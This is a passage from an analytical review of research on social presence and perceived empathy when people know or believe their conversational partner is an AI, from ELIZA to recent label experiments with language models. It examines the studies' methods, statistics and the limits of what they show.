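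Research on customers shows the same gap on a larger scale. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) combined 327 studies in which robots, chatbots or algorithms did the work of human staff. Customers tended to think less well of the automated agents than of human staff, but were about as likely to choose them or buy from them. *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that customers respond less favourably to AI agents on average.

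These results are better evidence about buying than about social presence. A customer needs only good coffee to buy from a robot, and may hardly notice a human barista either, so equal sales don't show equal social presence.

### Whether presence questionnaires record a feeling or a belief

In both pooled estimates, social presence scores change with what participants believe about their partner, and Felnhofer and colleagues classify social presence as a deliberate response. If the questionnaires measured only a perceptual illusion that knowledge doesn't affect, scores should stay much the same whatever participants believe. Either knowledge weakens the illusion more than its defenders accept, or the questionnaires also measure something else, such as participants' opinion of what their partner is.

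Appel and colleagues had this second worry about their own questionnaire. It also applies to the pooled results, since Zhou and colleagues also define social presence as being with "a real social partner". Oh and colleagues' review offers no behavioural check, because they excluded experiments that measured presence only through behaviour or physiology to make results easier to compare. All 12 findings on belief therefore rely on self-report.

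Participants' answers to one or two items about what the partner is could produce the whole gap. Zhou and colleagues' estimate of 0.28 amounts to about 0.4 points on the average of the five-item scale, which participants could produce by rating one item 1.9 points lower and leaving the other four unchanged. Felnhofer and colleagues' 0.65 would require rating two items about 2.2 points lower each. Two items on the scale are about what the partner is, the "sentient" one and the one about a computerised image.

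Yet participants are not simply repeating what the experimenter told them. If they were, the two groups would choose opposite ends of the scale on items like these, and their answers would differ by several standard deviations. Even on items that asked outright whether the partner could act on its own intentions, Zhou and colleagues found an average difference of only 0.71 standard deviations. People who accept that a character is a program evidently still answer near the middle of the scale, either because it seems somewhat alive to them or because they are unsure what the question means.

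Oh and colleagues' list allows a rough test of the wording objection, because it records which questionnaire each experiment used. Six of the 12 experiments used items written by Jeremy Bailenson's group. Bailenson is a co-author of the review, and his scale is the source of the "sentient" item. If that wording created the effect of belief, these six experiments should have found the effect more often than the others. Only two of them did, compared with four of the six that used other questionnaires. With so few experiments, this difference could easily be chance, and the other questionnaires may have had suggestive items of their own, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that Bailenson's wording created the effect.

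Ratings of the partner's behaviour offer a more useful comparison. In six of Zhou and colleagues' studies, participants rated machines and humans about equally on how actively they engaged and responded, with an average difference of −0.003 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.11). Across five studies of perceived empathy, the difference was −0.22, but the interval runs from −0.65 to 0.21, so empathy may follow the same pattern as either responsiveness or presence.

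This fits the suggestion that social presence depends partly on being answered, which disclosure does not contradict. After disclosure, a user might feel just as answered but no longer agree that she was with somebody real, so her total score would fall.

Wording may not explain the whole gap. Believing that another person is listening may produce a warmer or more vivid feeling of company, which questions about responsiveness would not measure. Anyone who still has the individual answers from Appel and colleagues' experiment could easily check this by recalculating the gap in presence without the two items about what the partner is. If the gap nearly vanished, it would mostly have been a difference in opinion about what the partner was. If it stayed about the same, participants who believed they were talking to a person probably did feel more that they were with someone.

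Research on customers points to another weakness in these questionnaires. Gelbrich and colleagues propose that dealing with a machine involves both social presence, the feeling of interacting with something humanlike, and "automated presence", the feeling of interacting with a machine. A customer can have both feelings, and may like the machine for being a machine. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026), which analyses 1,191 effect sizes, adds some evidence that people can see an automated agent as warm or competent without seeing it as humanlike. The analysis suggests that these impressions form side by side. It also found that machines lose much of their disadvantage in tasks that threaten a customer's self-esteem, such as private tutoring, where a wrong answer can be embarrassing.

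A chatbot user could be in a similar position. P4, who says that chatbots have no empathy but lets them comfort him, might feel both that something attentive is there and that it is a machine. If a questionnaire asks him to what extent he was with a "real" person, he may give a low score, from which we could not tell whether he felt alone.

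## How far results from scripted characters apply to systems that learn

Some people responded socially to simple characters they knew were programs. Language models converse far better than those characters did, so people who know ChatGPT is a program might respond to it at least as strongly, but the earlier finding doesn't establish that they will.

*The influence of persona and conversational task on social interactions* (2024), which is about an animated character whose speech a language model generates live, cites von der Pütten and colleagues' 2010 experiment as evidence that more realistic behaviour makes people act more socially. The experiment supports this only weakly, because nodding made people talk more but left most measures of social presence unchanged. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) argues that sophisticated language activates "users' fundamental social processing mechanisms",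 leading them to perceive a system as a genuine social actor.

The inference rests on three assumptions:

- **Cues.** Language models have at least as much of whatever people responded to in the older characters, and more of it produces a stronger response.
- **Beliefs.** Knowing that a partner is a program affects people now as it did then.
- **Length of contact.** A first meeting of a few minutes predicts how people will respond after months.

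The evidence for the assumption about cues is fairly good. The other two are much less secure.

### Who writes the words, what they depend on, and what the user believes

"Scripted" and "learned" describe where a partner's words come from. Researchers who contrast the two often also change what the user believes about the partner and whether its replies depend on what the user said, although all three can vary separately.

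The program in Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) followed rules written in advance, but its replies depended on what people typed. In a 2018 experiment by Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner, which Ho describes in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, people wrote replies that some participants attributed to a chatbot. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert and colleagues (2026) used text that a language model had generated beforehand for fictional characters.

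| Partner | Source of the words | Did replies depend on what the user said? | What users believed or heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual human of 2010 | Researchers, in advance | No, although some participants saw nods timed to their voice and head movements | A person or a program |
| ELIZA | Rules written in advance, filled in with the user's own words | Yes, through keywords | A program, though some took it for a person |
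| Ho, Hancock and Miner's partner | A hidden person, during the chat | Yes | A person or a chatbot |
| Kleinert and colleagues' fictional characters | A language model, before the chat | No | A person or an AI |
| ChatGPT | A language model, during the chat | Yes | Usually a program |

This inference applies results from the virtual human to ChatGPT, but the two differ in where their words come from and in whether their replies depend on the user. If people feel more presence with ChatGPT, we can't tell why from that comparison alone.

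Users can't see where words come from, so the source can affect them only through the words they read or what they believe about the source. A conversation with a person and an identical one with a program should therefore feel the same to someone who believes the same thing about both. Learning may affect social presence by improving a system's replies or changing what people believe about them, but it does not cause social presence directly.

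Lew and Walther (2023) make a related distinction between two explanations of how people respond to machines. In the first, which includes "computers are social actors", the response depends mainly on what the partner says. In the second, it depends mainly on who the user thinks is speaking, because people expect different things of different speakers.

The label "scripted" is too broad because it covers both recordings and live people who follow a script, and people can respond to the two differently. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* compared a live interviewer with some freedom, a live interviewer who kept to a script, and an automated video interview. Keeping to the script did not significantly lower the empathy that interviewees perceived, but automation did. Interviewees also showed less joy with the automated interviewer, although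 they rated their own engagement about the same. Prewritten words therefore need not be the problem, since a live interviewer who follows a script can still react to an answer with a smile or a pause, which a recording can't do. Interviewees may also respond differently to a recording because they know that nobody is there. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

### What ELIZA could respond to

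ELIZA's main set of rules imitated a psychotherapist who encourages patients to keep talking. People typed to it on a typewriter connected to a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The program searched each message for keywords, chose the one with the highest rank, split the sentence around it, and put part of the sentence into a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could discard the opening words and reply "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it might type "Please go on".

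ELIZA would probably have answered the woman who dreads her sister's move to Lisbon with "Tell me more about your family", because its rules marked "sister" as a family word. It would have given the same reply if her sister were getting married. ELIZA's replies depended on her words, but hardly on what she meant. Still, some of them were relevant, while the virtual human of 2010 had a face and a voice but gave no relevant replies. Researchers who call both "scripted" are grouping this virtual human with a text-only program that could respond to what people typed.

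ELIZA had a simple memory. It could store a sentence containing "my" and, when a later message had no keyword, return to it with a phrase such as "Earlier you said your sister is moving to Lisbon". According to Weizenbaum, it threw away everything else people typed.

Weizenbaum thought users supplied most of the apparent understanding themselves. If someone tells a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats. He wrote that this assumption helps the speaker keep a "sense of being heard and understood". But people may stop defending that impression after enough strange replies.

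Language models give users far fewer strange replies to explain away, which supports the assumption about cues. But ELIZA is also a reason to doubt that the gain will be large. The biggest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords, and some people were still very hard to convince that the program was not human. If so little made some users feel understood, much better replies may add less for them than the improvement in technology suggests.

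The reactions of people who took ELIZA for a human don't show how people respond when they know they are talking to a machine. Weizenbaum asked what people would believe about the program if an experimenter told them it was a machine, but left the question for future experiments.

Weizenbaum's best-known example of an informed user is his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time. After typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's secretary*, write that their research team discussed whether she and the "young lady" in his published sample conversation might be fictional, or composites of several users. The wording of that conversation changed between the archived and published versions. Berry and Ciston still accept that the secretary used ELIZA, and later added that they were fairly certain of her name.

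Even if the story about Weizenbaum's secretary is accurate, it is weak evidence of social presence. She may have felt that ELIZA was listening, but she asked for privacy from her employer, who was watching her type. Someone writing in a diary might ask for the same thing without feeling that the diary was company.

### When people write the chatbot's replies

Ho, Hancock and Miner used human chat partners because the chatbots of the time could not give good, specific answers to people who talked about their feelings. Their participants (98, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*) chatted online about either their schedule for the day or a concern and how they felt about it. The experimenters told some participants that the partner was a person and others that it was a chatbot.

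People who talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic, more understood and warmer towards their partner afterwards than people who described their schedules. Ho reports that participants benefited equally, and revealed just as much, whether they thought they were talking to a person or a chatbot.

This is a better guide than the 2010 experiment to belief about a responsive partner. Ho warned in Public Health Post that the result assumes chatbots can respond as well as people, which was then impossible. Language models have since removed much of that limitation in text, so the finding is more relevant to current chatbots than to those of 2018.

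But 98 people are too few to establish that the benefits were the same. If the four groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of the two beliefs had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.57 standard deviations or larger. Asking whether emotional talk helped *as much* with a supposed chatbot is harder still, because it compares two differences, each of which is uncertain. With about 24.5 people per group on average, the smallest gap between the two benefits that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting was:

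2.80 × √(4 ÷ 24.5) ≈ 1.13 standard deviations

Talking to a supposed chatbot could therefore have been noticeably less helpful without producing a statistically significant result. Feeling understood is also only part of social presence.

Ho's later doctoral dissertation, *Understanding the impact of conversational AI on supportive interactions* (2018), varied whether participants thought their partner was a chatbot or a person and whether its replies were validating or invalidating. Participants' immediate reactions depended on the kind of reply and apparently not on who or what they thought the partner was. But that belief did affect how they disclosed things about themselves and their later well-being. If this is right, a questionnaire given straight after the conversation could miss effects of disclosure that appear later.

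People also responded differently to a supposed human in an experiment where chatbots followed identical scripts. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that 22 people revealed more about themselves and felt more supported when they believed the chatbot was a person.

This result and Ho, Hancock and Miner's fit the threshold model, which predicts that belief matters less with a convincing partner than with a crude one. But both experiments were small, and they differed in more than the quality of the replies.

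### Machines that people imagined and machines that they met

Zhou and colleagues compared the "relational qualities" of machine partners that were run in different ways. These qualities combine ratings of the partner's rapport, responsiveness, empathy and commitment to a customer's needs.

| Machine partner | Studies | Difference (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined from a written description | 5 | −0.71 | −1.20 to −0.22 |
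| Human-operated | 8 | 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.39 |
| Autonomous | 4 | 0.02 | −0.17 to 0.22 |

People who only imagined dealing with a machine rated it much lower than others rated an imagined human. In studies where people actually interacted with a partner, the ratings did not differ significantly. For autonomous machines, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.12 to 0.17, which would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2, although it rests on four studies.

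This seems to support applying results from human-operated systems to autonomous ones. But Zhou and colleagues' machines had to perform as well as their human counterparts, so the autonomous ones must have had tasks they could do. A program that follows a short customer-service procedure well may still fail when someone wants to talk about a bereavement. The table doesn't show that people respond equally to human-operated and autonomous partners in open conversation, where the older programs were weakest.

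The deficit for imagined machines may also reflect what researchers asked. In the three studies that measured commitment to customers' needs, machines scored 0.87 lower than humans. Machines and humans did not differ significantly on rapport, responsiveness or empathy. If most of the customer studies used written descriptions, the large deficit for imagined machines could come from the question asked as much as from the lack of a real interaction.

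Zhou and colleagues had only nine studies of social presence, too few for the same breakdown. The pattern for relational qualities is a poor substitute, because people can rate a machine as equally responsive and still report less presence.

Their analysis also includes no studies of generative AI. They searched in February 2024 and found only a few, none of which met their criteria. Most of the machines in the studies they analysed used rules, older forms of machine learning or hidden operators. Their estimates are best used as a baseline for comparison with newer systems.

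### Whether better replies create more presence

The most direct evidence on cues comes from *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025), which compared two versions of a virtual child that trainee helpline counsellors can practise with. One version relied on rules, and the other added a language model to them. Participants found the version with the language model more believable, especially in how humanlike its behaviour was, and had a more positive attitude towards it. This version scored above the 75th percentile on measures related to social presence and emotional intelligence.

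Participants presumably knew that both versions were simulations, so the result is unlikely to come from different beliefs about whether the child was real. Differences in speed are also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers slowed the rule-based version to match the language model's delays. However, the language model still worked within a system of rules. The simulated child also described a problem to a counsellor, which is a different role from that of a chatbot that comforts its user.

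Relevant replies also seem to help when users know that their partner is a chatbot. *When a Chatbot Disappoints You* describes an experiment in which people evaluated a support chatbot more favourably when its feedback depended on what they had said than when it was generic. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* gives a reason to expect this, based on a model of intimacy in which closeness grows when one person reveals something personal and the other's response makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. A language model can write a response that has this effect even on a user who doubts that it understands or cares.

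More humanlike behaviour is not always better, though. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* reviews mixed results for chatbots that talk about their own supposed feelings and experiences. In one study, such a chatbot encouraged users to share deeper thoughts over time. In another, even deep self-disclosure by the chatbot did not create intimacy. A user who has just read that she is talking to an AI may welcome a humanlike question about Lisbon but find it absurd when the chatbot says, just as humanly, that it misses its sister, because she knows it has no family.

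The assumption about cues is therefore plausible for replies that respond closely to the user, but not for humanlike behaviour in general. Language models can produce both, and which one users encounter depends on how a company designs the chatbot.

### What people now believe about programs

Someone who was told in 2010 that an animated character was a program had probably talked to few programs before. A person who opens ChatGPT today may have used it hundreds of times and have firm views about what it can and can't do.

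Familiarity could weaken social presence. Weizenbaum wrote that once someone explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer thinks "I could have written that", but he offered no experiment. His argument suits ELIZA better than ChatGPT. A person who has learned ELIZA's rules can work out why it asked about her family, but learning that a language model predicts the next word doesn't let her work out why it gave a particular reply. Frequent users may also never learn how the model works.

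Zhou and colleagues found no robust trend by year of publication in the difference between machines and humans, for the 12 responses on which they had enough varied results. This is limited evidence against Heyselaar's view that social responses fade as a technology becomes ordinary. The 12 responses did not include social presence, and a chatbot in a 2020 study could have been as new to its users as a simpler character was to people in 2005.

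Experience can also raise the standard by which people judge a machine. The review *From robots to chatbots* reports that in the support-chatbot experiment, people judged a chatbot labelled as an expert more harshly when it gave generic feedback, whereas a non-expert that gave relevant feedback exceeded their expectations and did well. ELIZA might have impressed a user by mentioning her sister again, but a user who expects ChatGPT to remember her sister may notice only when it forgets.

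Some people are also hostile to AI. Kleinert and colleagues write that many find it unnatural and sometimes threatening, and suggest that the social benefits of talking to AI seem to fade once people realise what they are talking to. Participants in the older experiments had less reason to associate an animated interviewer with a threat to human relationships or jobs. If the word "AI" now raises those worries, labelling a system as AI could lower social presence even though the conversation is much better than in those experiments.

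But general hostility may not carry over fully into a particular conversation. In Zhou and colleagues' breakdown, people rated machines lower when they imagined them, but not significantly lower when they met them. The two kinds of study differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive. Still, a survey of attitudes to AI companions is a poor way to predict how much presence people would feel after 20 minutes with one.

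### From one session to months of use

*Controlled Yet Natural* used single 15-minute sessions, and most of the studies Zhou and colleagues analysed involved one meeting. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) extends "computers are social actors" to language models but notes that research on how people interact with AI still lacks a long-term, population-scale view.

Longer use could strengthen social presence. A chatbot that remembers last month's conversation can ask how things have gone since, which a character in a one-off experiment cannot do. Shared history also gives the user more occasions to feel understood. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes an experiment in which people talked to a social robot ten times over five weeks. Over that time, they revealed more, perceived the robot as more social and found its responses more comforting.

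In the three-week experiment with the chatbot Mitsuku that Heyselaar cites, by contrast, people found the relationship less intimate each time. The two experiments used different machines and different conversations, so the difference in results can't be attributed to time alone. Repeated contact probably makes a good partner more engaging and a repetitive one more tiresome. If so, researchers can't predict from the first session whether presence will rise or fall, and the quality of the machine's memory and later replies will matter more than the first impression.

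Surveys of long-term users can't easily show whether social presence grows with use, because people who dislike a chatbot tend to stop using it. Suppose 100 people try one, and 40 rate the social presence they feel at 5 out of 7 while the other 60 rate it at 3. The average is 3.8. Three months later the 60 have left, and the remaining 40 still rate it at 5. The average among current users is now 5, so presence might seem to have grown even though nobody's feelings changed. Researchers need to measure presence from the first session and keep in touch with the people who quit.

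## Language-model replies labelled as human or as AI

Language models can write replies that people accept as human, so researchers can now compare human and AI labels without a hidden operator or a recorded voice. Several teams have done so since 2024. Most found that the AI label lowers ratings, typically by a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, but the experiments closest to ordinary chatbot use had conflicting results. The teams mostly measured closeness or perceived empathy rather than social presence, and many of their participants never held a conversation.

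### Closeness to a fictional student

Kleinert and colleagues adapted the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers answer increasingly personal questions to become close quickly, into a 15-minute text exchange for 492 students in Germany, aged 18 to 35. Students answered each question and then read their partner's answer. Some had eight small-talk questions, and others had eight "deep-talk" questions, such as one about their most treasured memory. Only the deep-talk students took part in the comparison of labels. The researchers told 164 of them that their partner was a person and 170 that it was an AI.

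Under both labels, the partner's answers had been written in advance. On 19 February 2024, the researchers had asked PaLM 2, a Google language model, to invent six 25-year-old students and answer all the questions as each of them. For comparison, they used answers that six real students had written in a laboratory without seeing a partner's answers. The software sometimes waited 3 to 10 seconds before showing an answer, to imitate a live exchange, but nothing participants wrote could change what they read next. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a chatbot that responds to what its user has just typed.

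After the last question, participants chose one of nine pictures of two circles, which stood for themselves and their partner. The circles overlapped more from one picture to the next, and a higher score means greater closeness.

| Who wrote the answers | Partner labelled human | Partner labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Real students | 3.85 | about 3.7 |
| PaLM 2 | 4.48 | about 3.7 |
| Both combined | 4.17 | 3.72 |

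In Kleinert and colleagues' study, the AI label lowered closeness by 0.45 points overall (*p* = 0.028), a *d* of about 0.24. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.84 points, so the true effect could be anything from trivial to nearly half a standard deviation. The *d* and the interval are approximations derived from the study's published averages.

When labelled as human, PaLM 2's answers produced more closeness than the real students' answers (*d* of about 0.36). PaLM 2's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who wrote in this way. According to the article's title, AI outperforms humans in such conversations "only when labelled as human". The averages in the table fit that claim, but the test of whether the label affected the two kinds of text differently was not significant (*p* = 0.155), so the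 data do not establish the "only". In the threshold model, belief should matter less as the partner performs better. If the pattern in the averages is real, it is some evidence against that model, because the AI label reduced closeness more for the more engaging answers.

Much of the difference in closeness between the two labels appeared before the personal questions began. Participants also rated their closeness near the start, when they had exchanged only names, ages, places of residence and subjects of study. From then on, closeness rose by 1.21 points with a partner labelled human and by 1.03 with one labelled AI. Subtracting these gains from the final averages gives starting averages of about 2.96 and 2.69. The early difference was therefore about 0.27 of the final 0.45 points, and the remaining 0.18 is small enough to be chance. The AI label clearly lowered closeness, but there is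 no good evidence that it made closeness grow more slowly.

Kleinert and colleagues conclude that people form social bonds with a partner they know to be artificial. Closeness rose by about one point under the AI label, which supports this conclusion, but the experiment had no comparison condition with minimal social interaction. Readers can also feel close to a character in a novel after eight frank confessions, without feeling that the character is with them. A third group could have read the same answers as extracts from a novel. If closeness had risen by a point in that group too, the AI-labelled partner would have been no more of a companion than a fictional character.

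Most participants seem to have believed what the researchers told them. The researchers excluded only six people in the human-label experiment from the analysis for doubting that the exchange was live, though others may have had doubts they didn't report. People in the AI group learned about their partner from the consent form, so anyone who disliked the idea could leave before the start. If many did, the published gap is too small.

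### One sympathetic reply

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional experience and received an AI-generated reply labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. They rated the replies labelled as human as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The result held across different reply lengths, delays and language models.

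Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, quotes the procedure of one of the nine studies. Participants wrote about a recent experience, waited 60 seconds while they believed that an AI or another participant was composing an answer, and then read a single reply. With 725 participants and OpenAI's GPT-4, Rubin and colleagues found a difference in perceived empathy of *d* = 0.34. Zhao repeated the study with 272 participants and a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average rating was 9.15 out of 10 with the human label and 8.46 with the AI label (*d* = 0.47). The effect did not shrink with the newer model, but the sample was too small to show that it grew.

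Both averages are high. People who believed that software had answered them still thought the answer very empathic, which fits the view that much of the response remains after disclosure. But the question was about the reply, and someone can call a reply empathic without feeling that anyone is there. Zhao also reports a measure closer to social presence, positivity resonance, which covers mutual warmth, a mutual sense of being uplifted, and mutual trust. It averaged 77.6 out of 100 with the human label and 69.7 with the AI label. Rubin and colleagues had found a difference of similar size. But the items concern what *both* sides felt, so they have the same weakness as presence questionnaires that refer to a "real" person.

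In these studies the same model wrote the replies for both groups, but the replies differed because each one addressed what that participant had described. If people put less into a description meant for an AI, the model had less to respond to, and its reply may actually have been worse. The label would then have lowered ratings partly by changing the text of the replies. Showing both groups identical replies would rule this out.

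In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separately varied who wrote a message and who the recipient thought had written it. They measured whether people felt heard, meaning understood, validated and valued. According to Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, participants described an emotionally difficult situation, and either Microsoft's Bing Chat or a person answered. Bing Chat's messages made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but recipients felt less heard when they thought a message came from an AI. Outside raters thought the AI kept more consistently to emotional support, whereas human writers tended to slip into practical suggestions.

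Like Rubin and colleagues' procedure, this one involved a reply to something the participant had lived through, but not a continuing conversation. The woman who dreads her sister's move to Lisbon would get one kind paragraph and then say how heard she felt, without being able to find out whether the writer remembered Lisbon five messages later.

### Advice meant for somebody else

Festor and colleagues found a much weaker label effect among people who had no problem of their own to discuss. Participants read five pieces of advice to a friend facing a possible break-up. The pool contained 100 texts, half written by people and half by GPT-4, and the researchers had chosen the texts that earlier readers thought most human. Participants rated each text's quality and three kinds of empathy: whether the author seemed to detect the friend's feelings, share them, and want to help.

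In the first experiment, with 641 participants in the analysis, the label had no significant effect on any of the four ratings. Festor and colleagues had set a strict significance threshold of 1%. They also suspected that the label was too easy to miss, since 288 of the 931 recruits could not recall it correctly and were excluded. In the second experiment, they repeated the label on every page and added a picture of a person or a robot. Among the 500 participants who remained, the AI label significantly lowered ratings of quality (*d* = 0.26) and shared feeling (*d* = 0.21).

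Festor and colleagues conclude that the wording matters far more than beliefs about its author. This is fair for readers of other people's advice, because GPT-4's texts scored 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations higher than the human ones on quality and on detecting feelings. But they go too far in describing a "resistance" to the bias against AI. All four label effects in the second experiment would be significant at the usual 5% level. In the first, texts labelled as AI averaged lower than those labelled as human in all eight comparisons (four ratings for each of the two kinds of text).

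Unlike the others, that first experiment included a group that saw no label. Averaged over the eight comparisons, this group's ratings were 0.03 points below the human-label group's and 0.11 points above the AI-label group's on a five-point scale. Most of the small gap between the two labelled groups therefore comes from the "AI" label lowering ratings rather than the "human" label raising them. However, the differences are too small to be certain of, and readers who saw no label may have assumed that a person wrote the advice.

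Outside readers can also prefer a text that they know an AI wrote. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) had 556 people compare AI replies with replies from selected people, including expert crisis responders. Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate even when the researchers disclosed who had written each one. This is consistent with the label effect, because the better writing raised these readers' ratings more than any effect of the AI label lowered them. But they were judging replies to strangers, and people may well care more about who wrote a reply when it is meant for them.

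### Live exchanges

If the label affects a conversation in progress, the live experiments are where it ought to show, and they give three different answers.

The smallest experiment, reported in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025), had 22 participants. Each talked, in random order, to two identical scripted chatbots, one introduced as a research assistant named Sam and the other as "Chatbot D12". Participants revealed more about themselves to Sam and thought Sam was more comforting and more capable of feeling. However, Dolan reports that most of them suspected both partners were chatbots.

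If most participants didn't believe Sam was a person, that belief cannot explain most of the difference. Laban, one of the researchers, attributes the difference to the way they introduced the chatbot. A name like Sam is itself a social cue, while "Chatbot D12" sounds impersonal. Participants may also have hedged, since someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that Sam is a person has some reason to answer properly. Those who met both partners could also guess which one the researchers expected them to open up to. Some results favoured D12, which participants rated as slightly friendlier and answered with stronger emotions.

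*Beyond the Assigned Label* (Ebrahimi, Weisker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 187 people completed a single session with a mental-health chatbot under one of two labels, "AI-Aware" or "Human-Unaware". The label made no significant difference to perceived empathy, satisfaction or the impact of the session, and the conversations had much the same topics and tone in both groups. Ebrahimi and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the two conditions were equivalent. They also didn't check whether the label had changed what participants believed.

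The sample size also justifies their caution. Assuming two equal groups, an experiment with 187 participants has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.41 standard deviations or larger. If the true effect were 0.34, as in Rubin and colleagues' study, the experiment would miss it about one time in three. If it were 0.25, close to Kleinert and colleagues' estimate, the experiment would miss it more than half the time.

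*Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) presents the most serious challenge. In two of its experiments, participants described a recent unpleasant encounter and then chatted back and forth with the same GPT-4o chatbot. Half thought they were talking to a trained worker at a support hotline, and half knew it was an AI. Of the label experiments, these two are closest to the way people use ChatGPT, and participants responded more favourably to the AI label. In one of them, with 294 participants, the AI group thought the support more effective (*d* = 0.33) and felt freer to express negative emotions (*d* = 0.39).

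In both experiments, people in the AI group were also more likely to say that the chatbot had been more empathic than they expected. Before the larger of the two chats, participants rated their expectations of empathy at 6.2 out of 7 for humans and 2.8 for AI. A chatbot can exceed the lower expectation and still seem less empathic than a hotline worker who meets the higher one, so this result and Rubin and colleagues' can both be true.

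The ratings of effectiveness are harder to reconcile. The wording may have helped the AI, because the items asked whether people could "count on this form of support" after bad encounters, and a chatbot is more likely than a particular hotline worker to be available at any hour. Some people may also have doubted the hotline story and rated the "human" support lower because they felt deceived. Raveendhran and Foulk excluded nobody, so anyone who noticed that a supposed human was producing polished paragraphs within seconds stayed in the "human" group. When Raveendhran and Foulk used real people as the human partners in a later experiment, participants no longer rated the AI's support as significantly more effective.

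| Experiment | Kind of exchange | Belief in the label | Outcome with the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinert and colleagues | Answers written in advance | Six doubters excluded | Less closeness, shorter replies |
| Rubin and colleagues | A reply written for the participant | Some suspected that AI had helped the "human" | Less perceived empathy and support, worse mood |
| Yin and colleagues | A reply to the participant's own situation | Described as accepted | Felt less heard |
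| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Reading only | 103 of 616 excluded for failing the recall check | Lower quality, less shared feeling |
| Warren-Smith and colleagues | Live, with a fixed script | Most suspected a chatbot | Shorter replies, less comfort, slightly friendlier |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | Live, one session | Not checked | No significant difference |
| Raveendhran and Foulk, GPT-4o chats | Live | Nobody excluded for doubting | Empathy further above expectations, support more effective |

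No result in the table measures social presence. Replies labelled as AI did worst when people read prepared text or a reply to a single message, and their disadvantage is much less consistent in live chats. That could be because a partner's responsiveness matters more than its label, as the threshold model predicts. But the live experiments also differ from the rest in their questions and in how strongly participants believed the label.

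### Why an AI label might lower ratings

Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people who put less effort into a conversation may feel less close to their partner. Participants who thought their partner was an AI wrote about 182 words in total, compared with 198 for those who thought it was a person, and people who wrote more felt closer. The share of words about themselves, their emotions and other people was the same under both labels, so those who thought they were writing to an AI were no more guarded.

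Effort can account for only a small part of the gap, however. The difference in length is about 0.25 standard deviations, and the correlation between length and closeness is 0.26. Even if writing more caused people to feel closer, the shorter replies would lower closeness by 0.25 × 0.26 ≈ 0.065 standard deviations, or about 0.12 of the 0.45 points. The correlation could just as well arise because people write more to a partner they already like. Festor and colleagues' readers also gave lower ratings to advice labelled as AI, even though they wrote nothing.

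Dislike of AI is a simpler explanation that would apply to readers as well as writers, and some of the evidence fits it. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that people who were more accepting of AI beforehand perceived more empathy and got more from the session, and that the label's effect on perceived empathy depended on this acceptance. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found that an AI label made medical advice seem less reliable (*d* = 0.28) as well as less empathic (*d* = 0.27). Reliability has nothing to do with feeling that someone is present, so if a label lowers both ratings by about the same amount, the drop in empathy may be part of a general distrust.

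But the distrust was not completely general, since the label did not affect how comprehensible the advice seemed. The label also affects some parts of empathy more than others. According to Rubin and colleagues, replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them accounted for most of the label effect. Zhao found significant differences on those two aspects but not on understanding, and in Festor and colleagues' second experiment the label affected shared feeling more than the detection of feelings. People seem to lower their ratings most on the qualities they think a machine cannot have, which general hostility to AI would not explain.

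This selectiveness suggests that people value a reply partly because somebody chose to give it. A friend who writes back gives up time to do so and may feel something on your behalf, while a program gives up nothing to produce the same sentences. Rubin and colleagues found that replies labelled as human also lost some appeal when participants suspected that the supposed writer had used AI. Zhao did not find a significant effect of suspected AI help, but had far fewer participants. In Reis and colleagues' experiment, advice from "human + AI" seemed no more empathic than advice from AI alone. The absence of a person can't explain that result, because a doctor who consults an AI is still a person.

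People's choices are consistent with this. Festor and colleagues report that participants in Rubin and colleagues' studies would wait significantly longer for a human answer when an AI could answer at once. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports the same split between ratings and choices in its title, and *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, calls it a paradox. It is less paradoxical if people want somebody's attention as well as a well-worded reply, because they know from the AI label that they will get only the reply.

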